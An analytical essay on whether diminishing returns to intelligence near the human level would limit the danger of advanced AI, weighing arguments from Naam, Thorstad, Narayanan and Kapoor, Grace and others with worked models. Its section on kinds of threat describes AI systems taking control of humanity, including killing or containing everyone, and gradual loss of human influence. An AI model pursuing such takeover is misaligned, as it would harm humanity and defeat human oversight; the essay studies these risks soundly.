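# Would diminishing returns near human-level intelligence reduce the threat from advanced AI?

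## What does the argument from diminishing returns claim?

The argument from diminishing returns is an objection to the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could overpower humanity or do it lasting harm. Its proponents hold that extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond a point not far above the human level, so an AI system might outdo every living person at intellectual work and still gain no decisive advantage over people. Returns diminish when each further unit of input yields a smaller gain than the last, as when a second load of fertiliser adds less to a harvest than the first. For AI, the inputs are money, research and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model).

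The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) credited humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. The worry is that machines with still better brains might take that position from humans. A system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work is usually called a superintelligence. Someone who believes in diminishing returns can argue either that such a system is impossible or that it would not gain much from its greater intelligence.

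### The argument in steps

Few of its proponents set the argument out in full. Their separate claims fit together roughly like this:

1. Each further increase in money, compute and research buys less additional ability, and not far above the human level the gains become negligible or unaffordable.
2. Where AI systems do become abler than people, they perform only a little better at the tasks that matter, because skilled people already come close to the best possible performance.
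3. Slightly better performance brings only slightly more power over events.
4. Running many such systems at once, or running them very fast, does not change this.
5. AI systems could threaten humanity only if they had a large advantage in power.
6. So AI systems will not threaten humanity, however much people spend on them.

The claim about running many systems is easy to overlook. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, an opponent of the argument, states it explicitly. Gwern reconstructs a related argument from computational complexity, the theory of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. One of the eight steps in his reconstruction is that if each AI has only small long-term consequences, all AIs together have small ones too. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises.

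Steps 1 to 3 link inputs to ability, ability to performance at a task, and performance to power. Returns might flatten at any of these links, but where they flatten matters to the argument. Even if ability tops out just above the best human, a system at that limit may still win when tiny differences in performance decide who controls what. A limit on ability is therefore not enough without the claim about power. A hard limit on how much power anyone can get from good performance would be enough on its own, because it would hold for systems of any ability.

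### One link can flatten without the others

A hypothetical parcel firm uses software to plan its vans' routes. Of its yearly revenue of 100, it spends 50 on driving and 47 on everything else, leaving a profit of 3. The planned routes are already within 2 per cent of the shortest possible, so even a perfect planner would save only about 1. Greater planning ability would therefore add little to the planner's performance.

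But that saving raises the profit by a third, from 3 to 4. If rivals work on the same thin margin, the firm can cut its prices and take their customers. Gwern makes this point about logistics companies, where margins are a few percentage points and eliminating the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency is worth a great deal. If the city instead assigned each firm a fixed district by law, better routes would win no customers. The difficulty of writing a better planner does not depend on any of these facts, and the work might take an afternoon or ten years.

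People who make the argument disagree about which link has diminishing returns. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer, focused on the link from inputs to ability in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross. He argued that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to build, so self-improving AI would slow down rather than run away. He was arguing against a sudden ascent, not against danger from AI in general. William Hertling offered "a slight rebuttal" to the posts in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (February 2014). He compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

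The political writer Curtis Yarvin puts the argument most bluntly. In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, he states that there is "no AI risk" because returns to intelligence diminish and the smartest people alive are near the top of the curve. One of his examples is the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody has seen. A brilliant AI might use portraits and DNA to make a better guess than any person could, but the emperor's doctor would still get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with callipers. His other example is a system administrator who acts only on messages that make sense to him and reach him through channels he trusts, so his mind, rather than the AI's, limits what anyone can talk him into.

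The nose example shows that intelligence cannot replace a missing measurement, though an AI system that can order the measurement is in the same position as the doctor. Yarvin's argument also requires that people have already found most of the patterns in the data they have, and the example doesn't show that. Yarvin's own illustration was the search for servers that an attacker could break into with a simple web request. A reader replied below the post with a counterexample, Log4Shell, a flaw that had been in open-source code on millions of machines for years before anyone noticed it.

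Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they think people are already near the limit at some important tasks, including forecasting and persuasion. Their main argument concerns power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that capability leads to loss of control only if it first turns into power, and they want society to prevent that through audits, monitoring, restricted access and similar measures. On this view, greater capability brings AI little extra power partly because of policy, and only as long as people and institutions decline to hand power over. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, later restated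 the thesis as a "long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society.

Others raise diminishing returns as one doubt among many. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) lists a possible lack of headroom (the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible) alongside a dozen or so other gaps in the case for existential risk. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom, and despite the gaps she calls the risk a reasonable concern.

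The opponents don't all attack the same step either. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, doesn't dispute the claims about ability, but argues that systems with merely human skills could outnumber humanity and command more resources. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* reject the ceiling itself. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, they see no reason in advance to put the limit on how much a learner can get out of each example in any particular place, "certainly not at 'the human level'". That is a fair challenge to anyone who asserts a ceiling without explaining what would cause it, though it isn't evidence that the limit is far away. The debate was still going in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, framed the question as whether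 artificial intelligence is normal.

### Diminishing returns are not a ceiling

A ceiling is a level of ability above which further gains are impossible, impractical or almost worthless. Diminishing returns need not produce one. In the standard example, ability equals the base-2 logarithm of compute, so every doubling of compute adds one point, without limit. By contrast, the curve ability = 10 × (1 − 1/compute) has a ceiling at 10.

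| Compute | Logarithmic curve | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 9.99 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 9.99999 |

Returns diminish on both curves. On the logarithmic one, going from 1 to 2 units of compute raises ability by one point, while at 1,024 units one more unit adds only about 0.0014. Yet with enough compute, ability on this curve can pass any level. If compute doubles every year, ability rises by a point every year, with no flattening over time. But a score of 30 takes about a billion units and a score of 40 about a trillion, so a builder with a fixed budget soon reaches a ceiling in practice.

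Another problem with curves like these is that points of ability have no natural size. Relabeling the scale so that each old point counts as a doubling turns the logarithm into a straight line. The claim that returns to compute diminish therefore means little until someone specifies what an extra point allows a system to do, and that depends on the later links.

Gwern gives an example from biology. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons and a cat about 760 million, eleven times as many, but the cat is hardly eleven times as good at outwitting mice. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. He suggests that each added neuron improved behaviour less than the one before, by any informal measure, but humans still reshaped the planet.

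This is good evidence that flattening at the first link can coexist with enormous power at the end of the chain, but weaker evidence that individual brainpower produced that power. Elephants have about 267 billion neurons but nothing like human power, although Gwern attributes much of their neuron count to running a huge body. Grace credits accumulated and shared discoveries for human power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can have drinks sent from across the oceans. If she is right, a ceiling on individual intelligence matters less than it seems to for people, and perhaps for machines.

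### Which humans?

"Human-level" can mean the level of a typical worker, the best living expert, a whole organisation, or all of humanity acting together. Karnofsky's standard is a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. A skilled professional is a sensible benchmark for this, so a human-level system is about as good as a skilled professional at most work people can do from a computer.

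A higher ceiling on AI's abilities is more believable but offers less protection. A ceiling at the level of the typical worker would be very reassuring, but it can't be the limit of what is possible, since experts already exceed it. A ceiling at the level of the best expert is harder to rule out, though its proponents still have to explain why evolution happened to stop so near the maximum. If the ceiling is what a large organisation can do, a single system might equal the whole staff of a research laboratory. A ceiling at the level of all humanity would be no comfort.

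Switching between meanings also creates errors in the opposite direction. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. We should not expect a system somewhat cleverer than one person to match what a society does. Her footnote gives an exception. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, then the first AI system to solve a 10 has only slightly passed the best human, but it has also passed all of humanity.

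People also get better tools, including AI tools, which raises the human performance that AI is compared against. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor even say that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. That comparison is reasonable as long as the people contribute something. In chess, as they concede, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, so the person is only nominally in charge.

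### Quality, speed and number

So far "ability" has mostly meant the quality of thought. Bostrom's later book, also called *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three ways a system could exceed people, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller interacting intellects and does best at work that can be split into parallel parts. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, though it isn't necessarily faster.

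A limit on the quality of an AI's thinking would not limit its speed or the number of copies that can run. Suppose no machine can have an idea that a skilled professional couldn't. A system that thinks fifty times as fast as that professional would still get through a year's thinking in about a week. Many copies of the same trained model can also run at once, and the number depends on how much hardware there is.

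How much AI systems would gain from speed and numbers is a separate question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human slowness irrelevant in most areas, because few real tasks require rapid calculation or fast reactions. Grace treats the total quantity of machine thought as an open empirical question. Grace thinks systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, but systems that together match a million present-day civilisations probably can. The cases of interest lie between those two, and the quality of a single mind does not determine where a given set of systems falls.

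### Threat of what?

Critics and defenders of the argument often have different disasters in mind. Four are worth keeping apart:

- Takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. Karnofsky means defeat literally: the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.
- Seizure of power by a few people, such as the heads of a company or a faction within a government, who use AI systems to dominate everyone else.
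- Misuse, in which people use AI systems to cause harm deliberately, without necessarily wanting to rule anyone.
- Gradual loss of human influence. AI systems slowly come to hold more of the resources and make more of the decisions, until people can no longer steer. Grace distinguishes this route from rapid destruction.

The claim that only a large advantage in power is dangerous was made about AI takeover. It fits that case best, because the AI systems would have to beat everyone who resisted. A small group seizing power has to beat its human rivals, who may have AI systems of their own. Someone misusing AI has to get past the defenders of one particular target. People may gradually lose influence even to AI systems with no advantage in ability, if those systems do a job about as well as a person and cost less.

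## Would AI progress slow down near the human level?

The first step in the argument concerns how inputs affect ability, and Ramez Naam's posts from early 2014 contain the simplest model of this. The model supports his case against a sudden ascent, but it also puts the limit well above the self-improving system's starting point.

### Naam's model, worked through

Naam defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research. In the passages Gwern quotes, Naam suggests that the difficulty of creating a mind might rise with the square or cube of its intelligence, or exponentially. The model also assumes that a mind at level 1 can build one at level 2, and that a designer twice as intelligent does twice as much work.

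Suppose the work needed to design a mind equals the square of its level. A level-2 mind then takes 4 units of work, so a level-1 designer must be able to do 4 units to build one. A level-2 designer can do 8 units in the same time, enough to design a mind at level √8, or about 2.83. Each generation reaches twice the square root of the previous level, giving 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and so on. The sequence approaches 4 but never passes it, because a level-4 designer can do 16 units of work, which is exactly what another level-4 mind takes.

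So there is no runaway, but the level still climbs toward a limit of four times its starting value, with most of the gain in the first three generations. If level 1 stands for the whole team that built the machine, as it does in Naam's first post, the machines end up four times as good at AI research as that team.

The limit also depends heavily on how fast the difficulty rises, which Naam had no way to measure:

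| Work needed to build a mind at level x | Limit, starting from level 1 |
|---|---|
| x³ | 2.83 |
| x² | 4 |
| x^1.5 | 8 |
| x^1.1 | 2,048 |
| x | none |

In his first post, Naam gives a lower figure. He says that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, which is level 1.41 (the square root of 2) if the makers are at level 1. That assumes a level-1 designer can build only another level-1 mind. But then the makers could not have built their level-2 AI unless they had more time or money than the AI gets.

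Gwern replies that Naam holds resources fixed, and Naam himself says that his curves leave out new hardware arriving over time. If hardware converts directly into research work and every generation has ten times the original amount, the limit rises from 4 to 40, because a level-40 designer can then do 4 × 40 × 10 = 1,600 units of work, which equals 40². If the hardware instead doubles with each generation after the first, the levels run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and they keep doubling for as long as the hardware does. The limit in this model depends on the available hardware, and nothing ties it to the human level.

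### Thorstad's case and the best answer to it

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes a fuller case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which would require explosive growth. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, then gives four reasons to doubt it.

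Good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress, because a program that spends a tenth of its time on a step nobody can speed up will never run more than ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Performance has also lagged far behind computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but Thorstad doubts that many people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

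The case for explosive growth can rest on thin evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Naam's model, this means that difficulty rises no faster than the level of intelligence. Chalmers's evidence was the gap between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad seems right to reply that a single comparison from the first days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show how difficulty changes later.

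But none of this gives a reason to expect a slowdown at the human level in particular. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he allows that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not much hinder "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. One of his own examples is evidence against a slowdown. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at the usual pace because the industry put in vastly more money and labour. Naam's limit of four times the human level is fully consistent with Thorstad's view, since it is far below a thousand times.

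In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson use this gap to separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety. This is a good answer to anyone who cites Thorstad to show that AI will stay near the human level, but it doesn't prove the weak version. That would require evidence about how better AI affects AI research.

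### Why stop at the human level in particular?

Anyone who puts the ceiling near people needs a cause that has something to do with people. There are two serious candidates.

One reason progress might slow near the human level is that language models start by learning to predict text, most of which was written by people. A model that imitated those people perfectly would write only as well as they do. On this view, models improve quickly while they catch up with what people already know, then more slowly once they have to discover things for themselves.

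Imitation alone can already give a system broader knowledge than any single person has, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written. To surpass the best person in one field, a system needs to learn from something other than human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. After three days, it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Models can also learn this way in mathematics and programming, where proofs and programs can be checked automatically, by attempting millions of problems and learning from what works.

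Most work offers no such check. Tom Reed argues in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (May 2026) that a system needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only source is slow, laborious interaction with the real world. A business plan takes years to succeed or fail, however fast the planner thinks. If Reed is right, a general superintelligence can't emerge quickly inside a data centre.

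*Foom & Doom 1* replies that humans built companies and went to the moon without any cleverer being to guide them. Learners can therefore go beyond everything their teachers knew, so human data is not a permanent ceiling. The example is weaker evidence about speed, because people took thousands of years and did much of their learning by the slow route that Reed describes. Present systems also don't learn from experience as people do. The research organisation Epoch AI built a test around a complex board game to see whether models improve at a hard task by attempting it, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that they seem to struggle. So a shortage of human examples is a good reason to expect slower progress where results are hard to check, but not to expect a general halt.

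The other possible reason to expect a slowdown comes from evolution. Larger brains helped our ancestors, but human brains stopped growing long ago. According to this argument, natural selection would have kept increasing our intelligence if further gains had been useful, so the returns must have run out at about our level.

Natural selection stops favoring larger brains once their drawbacks reduce the number of surviving children more than the added intelligence increases it. This can happen while a larger brain would still make its owner noticeably cleverer. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and our ancestors had to find those calories. A larger skull is also heavier to carry and harder to fit through the birth canal. Birth doesn't limit the size of a machine, and its builders can supply far more power than the 20 watts or so that a brain uses.

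This reply explains why brains did not get bigger, but not why they did not get better at the same size. Improved wiring needs no wider birth canal, and selection has been working on nervous systems for more than half a billion years. It may have come close to the best wiring for a brain made of neurons, but neurons carry signals at around 100 metres per second at most, and evolution could reach a design only through small changes that each left a viable animal. Evolution also could not copy what one adult had learned directly into another. John von Neumann's brain came from the same evolutionary process as everyone else's, which suggests that the typical human was not at the limit even for brains made of neurons.

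### Chess and Go programs went past the champions

Games are the best place to see what diminishing returns look like when a machine passes through the human range, because players have ratings. The usual system is named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

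Under the Elo rating system, a player facing an equally rated opponent has an expected score of 0.5 per game. The expected score rises to about 0.76 for a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent, 0.91 for 400 points, and 0.99 for 800 points. It depends only on the rating gap, so a player rated 1,600 has the same expected score against one rated 1,400 as a player rated 3,000 has against one rated 2,800.

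Thorstad cites work by the computer scientist Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear growth in chess and Go ratings. They found similar results for protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In one sense he is right, since each extra rating point requires multiplying the computing power again.

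Yet chess and Go programs surpassed the best human players without stalling near their level. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in amateur chess tournaments at about the level of an ordinary club player. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs kept improving, and a free one on a laptop can now beat any grandmaster. Progress in Go was faster at the end. As late as 2014 the best Go programs needed a head start of several stones against a professional. AlphaGo beat the European champion without one in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol five months later.

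Progress can be steady even when returns are diminishing. Suppose every doubling of compute adds 60 points to a chess program's rating. Going from 1,500 to 2,850, roughly from club player to world champion, then takes 22.5 doublings, or about six million times the compute. Returns to compute diminish steeply in this example, but if compute doubles every eighteen months, the program improves at a steady pace and reaches the champion's rating in about 34 years, without slowing down as it gets close.

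The Elo scale also hides some of the gain. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so if a rating rises linearly, the odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his critics to name a measure that shows exponential improvement, and these odds are one. But they are the same results expressed on a different scale, so they don't show which scale is right for measuring intelligence.

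Chess and Go are unusually well suited to machines because the rules never change and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can practise without limit. The superhuman play of programs in these games shows that the human level is not a natural stopping point for machine ability, but it is weaker evidence about work where practice is slow and success is a matter of opinion.

### More compute, smaller gains

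Language models face diminishing returns as well. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Users could see a large improvement each time, but in most fields people would expect at least that much from a 70-fold increase in resources.

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. A scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020 made loss proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. Better algorithms help, but Ord points out that they mostly reduce the compute needed by a constant factor and don't change the shape of the curve. Halving the loss would then still take about a million times as much compute, but the starting amount would be smaller.

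Ord concludes that AI progress is impressive over time but poor per unit of resource. The two differ because the inputs have grown so quickly. He cites estimates that training compute was rising fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. He adds that halving a model's loss might make it far more than twice as valuable in practice, so returns measured by usefulness could look quite different.

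Checking whether the gains have begun to flatten requires a measure that stays useful longer than any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch sets its arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia adds that only the differences between scores are meaningful, and that scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

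On this index, the best models have been improving faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warns that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar acceleration in the length of task that models can complete. A later analysis by Epoch AI finds steady improvement of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature improved by only 6 points a year. Neither of Epoch AI's analyses shows progress levelling off, although the introduction of reasoning models evidently accounts for much of the recent speed.

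The index also rises with the logarithm of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 4.5 points for a doubling and 15 for a tenfold increase. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the index should rise by about 16 points a year, close to what Epoch observes. The steady line therefore mainly reflects the continued multiplication of inputs.

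Training budgets can't keep growing rapidly forever. A budget of $1 billion that tripled every year would exceed the output of the whole world economy after eleven years. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would delay the slowdown, while shortages of power or capital could bring it forward. Local opposition could also bring it forward. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits could plausibly impose a practical ceiling on AI progress, but their timing depends on money, electricity and politics, so it would be a coincidence if they took hold just as AI systems matched skilled professionals.

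There is also some chance that someone will find a method that scales better. Ord notes that humans become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet's worth of text, so far more efficient ways of learning must exist. Anyone who found one could immediately run it on data centres built for the less efficient methods.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

Naam asked what happens when AI systems design their own successors, which was a thought experiment in 2014. By 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described AI as already speeding up the company's own research, but said that a system able to develop its successor alone did not yet exist and was "not inevitable".

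According to Cunningham and eight other economists, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1 for this feedback to sustain an acceleration without growth in human researchers or compute.

1. The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research inputs grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
2. The response of research to ability, meaning how much more research gets done when the models improve by one index point.
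3. The response of ability to better algorithms. They take this from the compute slope, 6.5.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the Epoch index must raise AI research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

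Nobody has properly measured how much productivity rises with each point, so the economists make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. That is below 15 per cent, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give 4.4 per cent a point.

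At 9 per cent, the product of the three quantities is a little under 0.6. The corresponding number in Naam's square model is 0.5, because each generation depends on the square root of the one before. Both numbers are below 1, so the feedback dies out in both cases, but it still adds to progress before it does. At just under 0.6, an improvement in algorithms leads to a further one a little over half as large, which leads to another, and the series adds up to more than twice the original gain. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise allows for a middle case in which feedback speeds up progress by some multiple without causing an explosion.

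*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents the same threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for a disease. Above 1, each improvement grows over successive development cycles, and below 1 it dies away. The threshold isn't tied to a particular level of ability. AI development could cross it before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be very fast without crossing it. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, which describes Davidson's version of the model, notes that even above the threshold, returns to software research would eventually worsen and the doublings would slow down.

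The 9 per cent estimate is an average over a period when the effect was probably growing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Both companies have an interest in looking advanced, but the upward trend is hard to doubt.

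Bottlenecks tend to slow progress. New ideas need testing, and even cleverer researchers would need compute to run the experiments. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might gain little from them. AI may also improve one part of the process until another part limits the overall pace. And if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a much more intelligent AI can't make it more than twice as efficient. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, with more waste and repetition as laboratories assign more agents to a problem. It still predicts momentous changes within a few years.

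Two of the nine economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also called their calibration "very loose", which is fair because its most important number rests on a staff survey.

An acceleration might also be narrow. The feedback depends on systems that are good at AI research, and much of that work, like mathematics and programming, has results a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues consider a rapid advance in such areas more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI systems could then be far better than people at writing software and proving theorems while remaining about as good as a skilled professional at running a business or settling a dispute.

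## How much better than people could anything be at the tasks that matter?

An AI system cannot exceed the best possible performance at a task, however able it becomes. No machine can beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because careful play guarantees at least a draw. The argument from diminishing returns assumes that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance at the tasks that would decide a conflict between people and machines.

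### Where people leave room for improvement

Grace thinks there is probably little room to improve on human performance in solved games, nearly perfect products, and chaotic systems that nobody can predict for long. She expects much more room in contests against an opponent, work limited by how fast somebody can think, and tasks that people do inefficiently.

Draughts shows that even in a contest, the best human can leave little room for improvement. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten games in about forty years of serious play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so even a perfect opponent would probably have drawn most of its games against Tinsley. Chess and Go champions turned out to be much further from perfect play.

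Large electrical transformers already pass on more than 99 per cent of the power they receive, so no designer can make them much more efficient. But the room for improvement depends on how narrowly we define the task. Candle-makers in 1850 may have been close to making the best possible candle, but light bulbs later lit houses far better. Anyone who argues that people are near the limit of what is possible has to show that no other method could achieve the same goal much better.

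The speed of progress in mathematics and much of programming depends mainly on thinking, because a person can test ideas at a desk. Drug trials take years however clever the doctors are, because patients take that long to get better or worse. Better thinking could still save time, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A system that was better at picking drugs that work would spend fewer years on failed trials.

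### Hard problems are hard for brains too

Some critics of AI risk appeal to computational complexity. For many problems, the best known methods require work that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so an enormous increase in ability makes it possible to solve only slightly larger problems.

A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns has about 61 million billion possible routes. A method from the 1960s finds the best one in roughly 400 million steps, but each extra town more than doubles the work. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about nine more towns in the same time. Returns to computing power diminish steeply on this problem, and no one knows whether greater intelligence could change that.

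Gwern's essay on complexity gives several reasons why this limits AI less than it seems to. Results about hardness usually concern the hardest problems of a given size, and real problems are often much easier. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the hardest problems of that size are infeasible to solve. People also rarely need the exact answer, and standard approximate methods typically find a route within a few per cent of the shortest, even with many thousands of points.

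Constant factors also make no difference in complexity theory. If one program always runs a thousand times as fast as another, both are in the same class, because their running times grow in the same way as the problem gets larger. But the faster program could finish in a day what would take the slower one nearly three years.

The limits prevent both people and machines from solving certain problems exactly, but they don't show that people are anywhere near those limits. Nobody could find the best route through 85,900 points by hand.

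Encryption is a case where complexity does protect people. A common kind of secret key has 128 binary digits, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Unless the cipher has a hidden weakness, a superintelligence couldn't guess the key either. But as with the candle, there may be other ways to reach the goal. A thief who wants the message may get it by bribing a clerk or finding a flaw in the software that stores it.

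Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately extends a useful forecast by less than a week, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by about 20 days. This holds for any forecaster, so beyond some date even a superintelligence will know no more than the seasonal averages.

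Controlling events takes much less foresight than predicting them. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its handle will fall, but a juggler can keep it upright on his palm by correcting each wobble. An AI system that could watch events and respond to them would not need to know months ahead how they would turn out.

### Are people already universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more ambitious reason to doubt that anything could be far above people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that can exist. He compares this to the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so no computer can calculate something that the others never could. Deutsch thinks a machine could exceed people in speed and memory, but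 that people can use tools to increase their own.

If he is right, nothing could surpass people the way people surpass ants. An AI system might have an idea first, but people could in principle come to understand it. This is a serious argument against one picture of superintelligence, in which machines think thoughts that no human mind could hold.

Universality is a weak argument against large practical differences, because it only concerns what is possible with unlimited time and memory. A home computer from 1985 is universal in the same sense as a modern data centre. If it runs a million times more slowly, it needs about 2,700 years to do a job that takes the data centre a day. People differ a good deal too. If Deutsch is right, a schoolboy and a professor of mathematics are both universal explainers, but only the professor will prove a new theorem this year. Following an explanation is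 also much easier than finding it, and in a contest the side that finds it first may use it before the other side has a chance to follow it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are near the ceiling is specific enough to test, unlike most such claims. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams, and especially if they have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

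They think AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. At many others, they expect a high irreducible error, which nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit. They concede that their predictions are not fully precise, since it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. A poorly calibrated forecaster might, for example, call events 70 per cent likely when they happen only half the time.

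The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, illustrates irreducible error. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 60 per cent. A forecaster who knows this and says 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens (0.4 squared) and 0.36 if it doesn't (0.6 squared). On average that comes to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Perfect knowledge of the chance is worth only 0.01. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, then:

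expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't reduce the p(1 − p) part of the error, only the rest. If a person says 55 per cent when the true chance is 60, no AI system could improve on the person's score by more than 0.0025. The irreducible part almost disappears for events that are nearly certain to happen or not to happen, and is about 0.01 at a true chance of 99 per cent.

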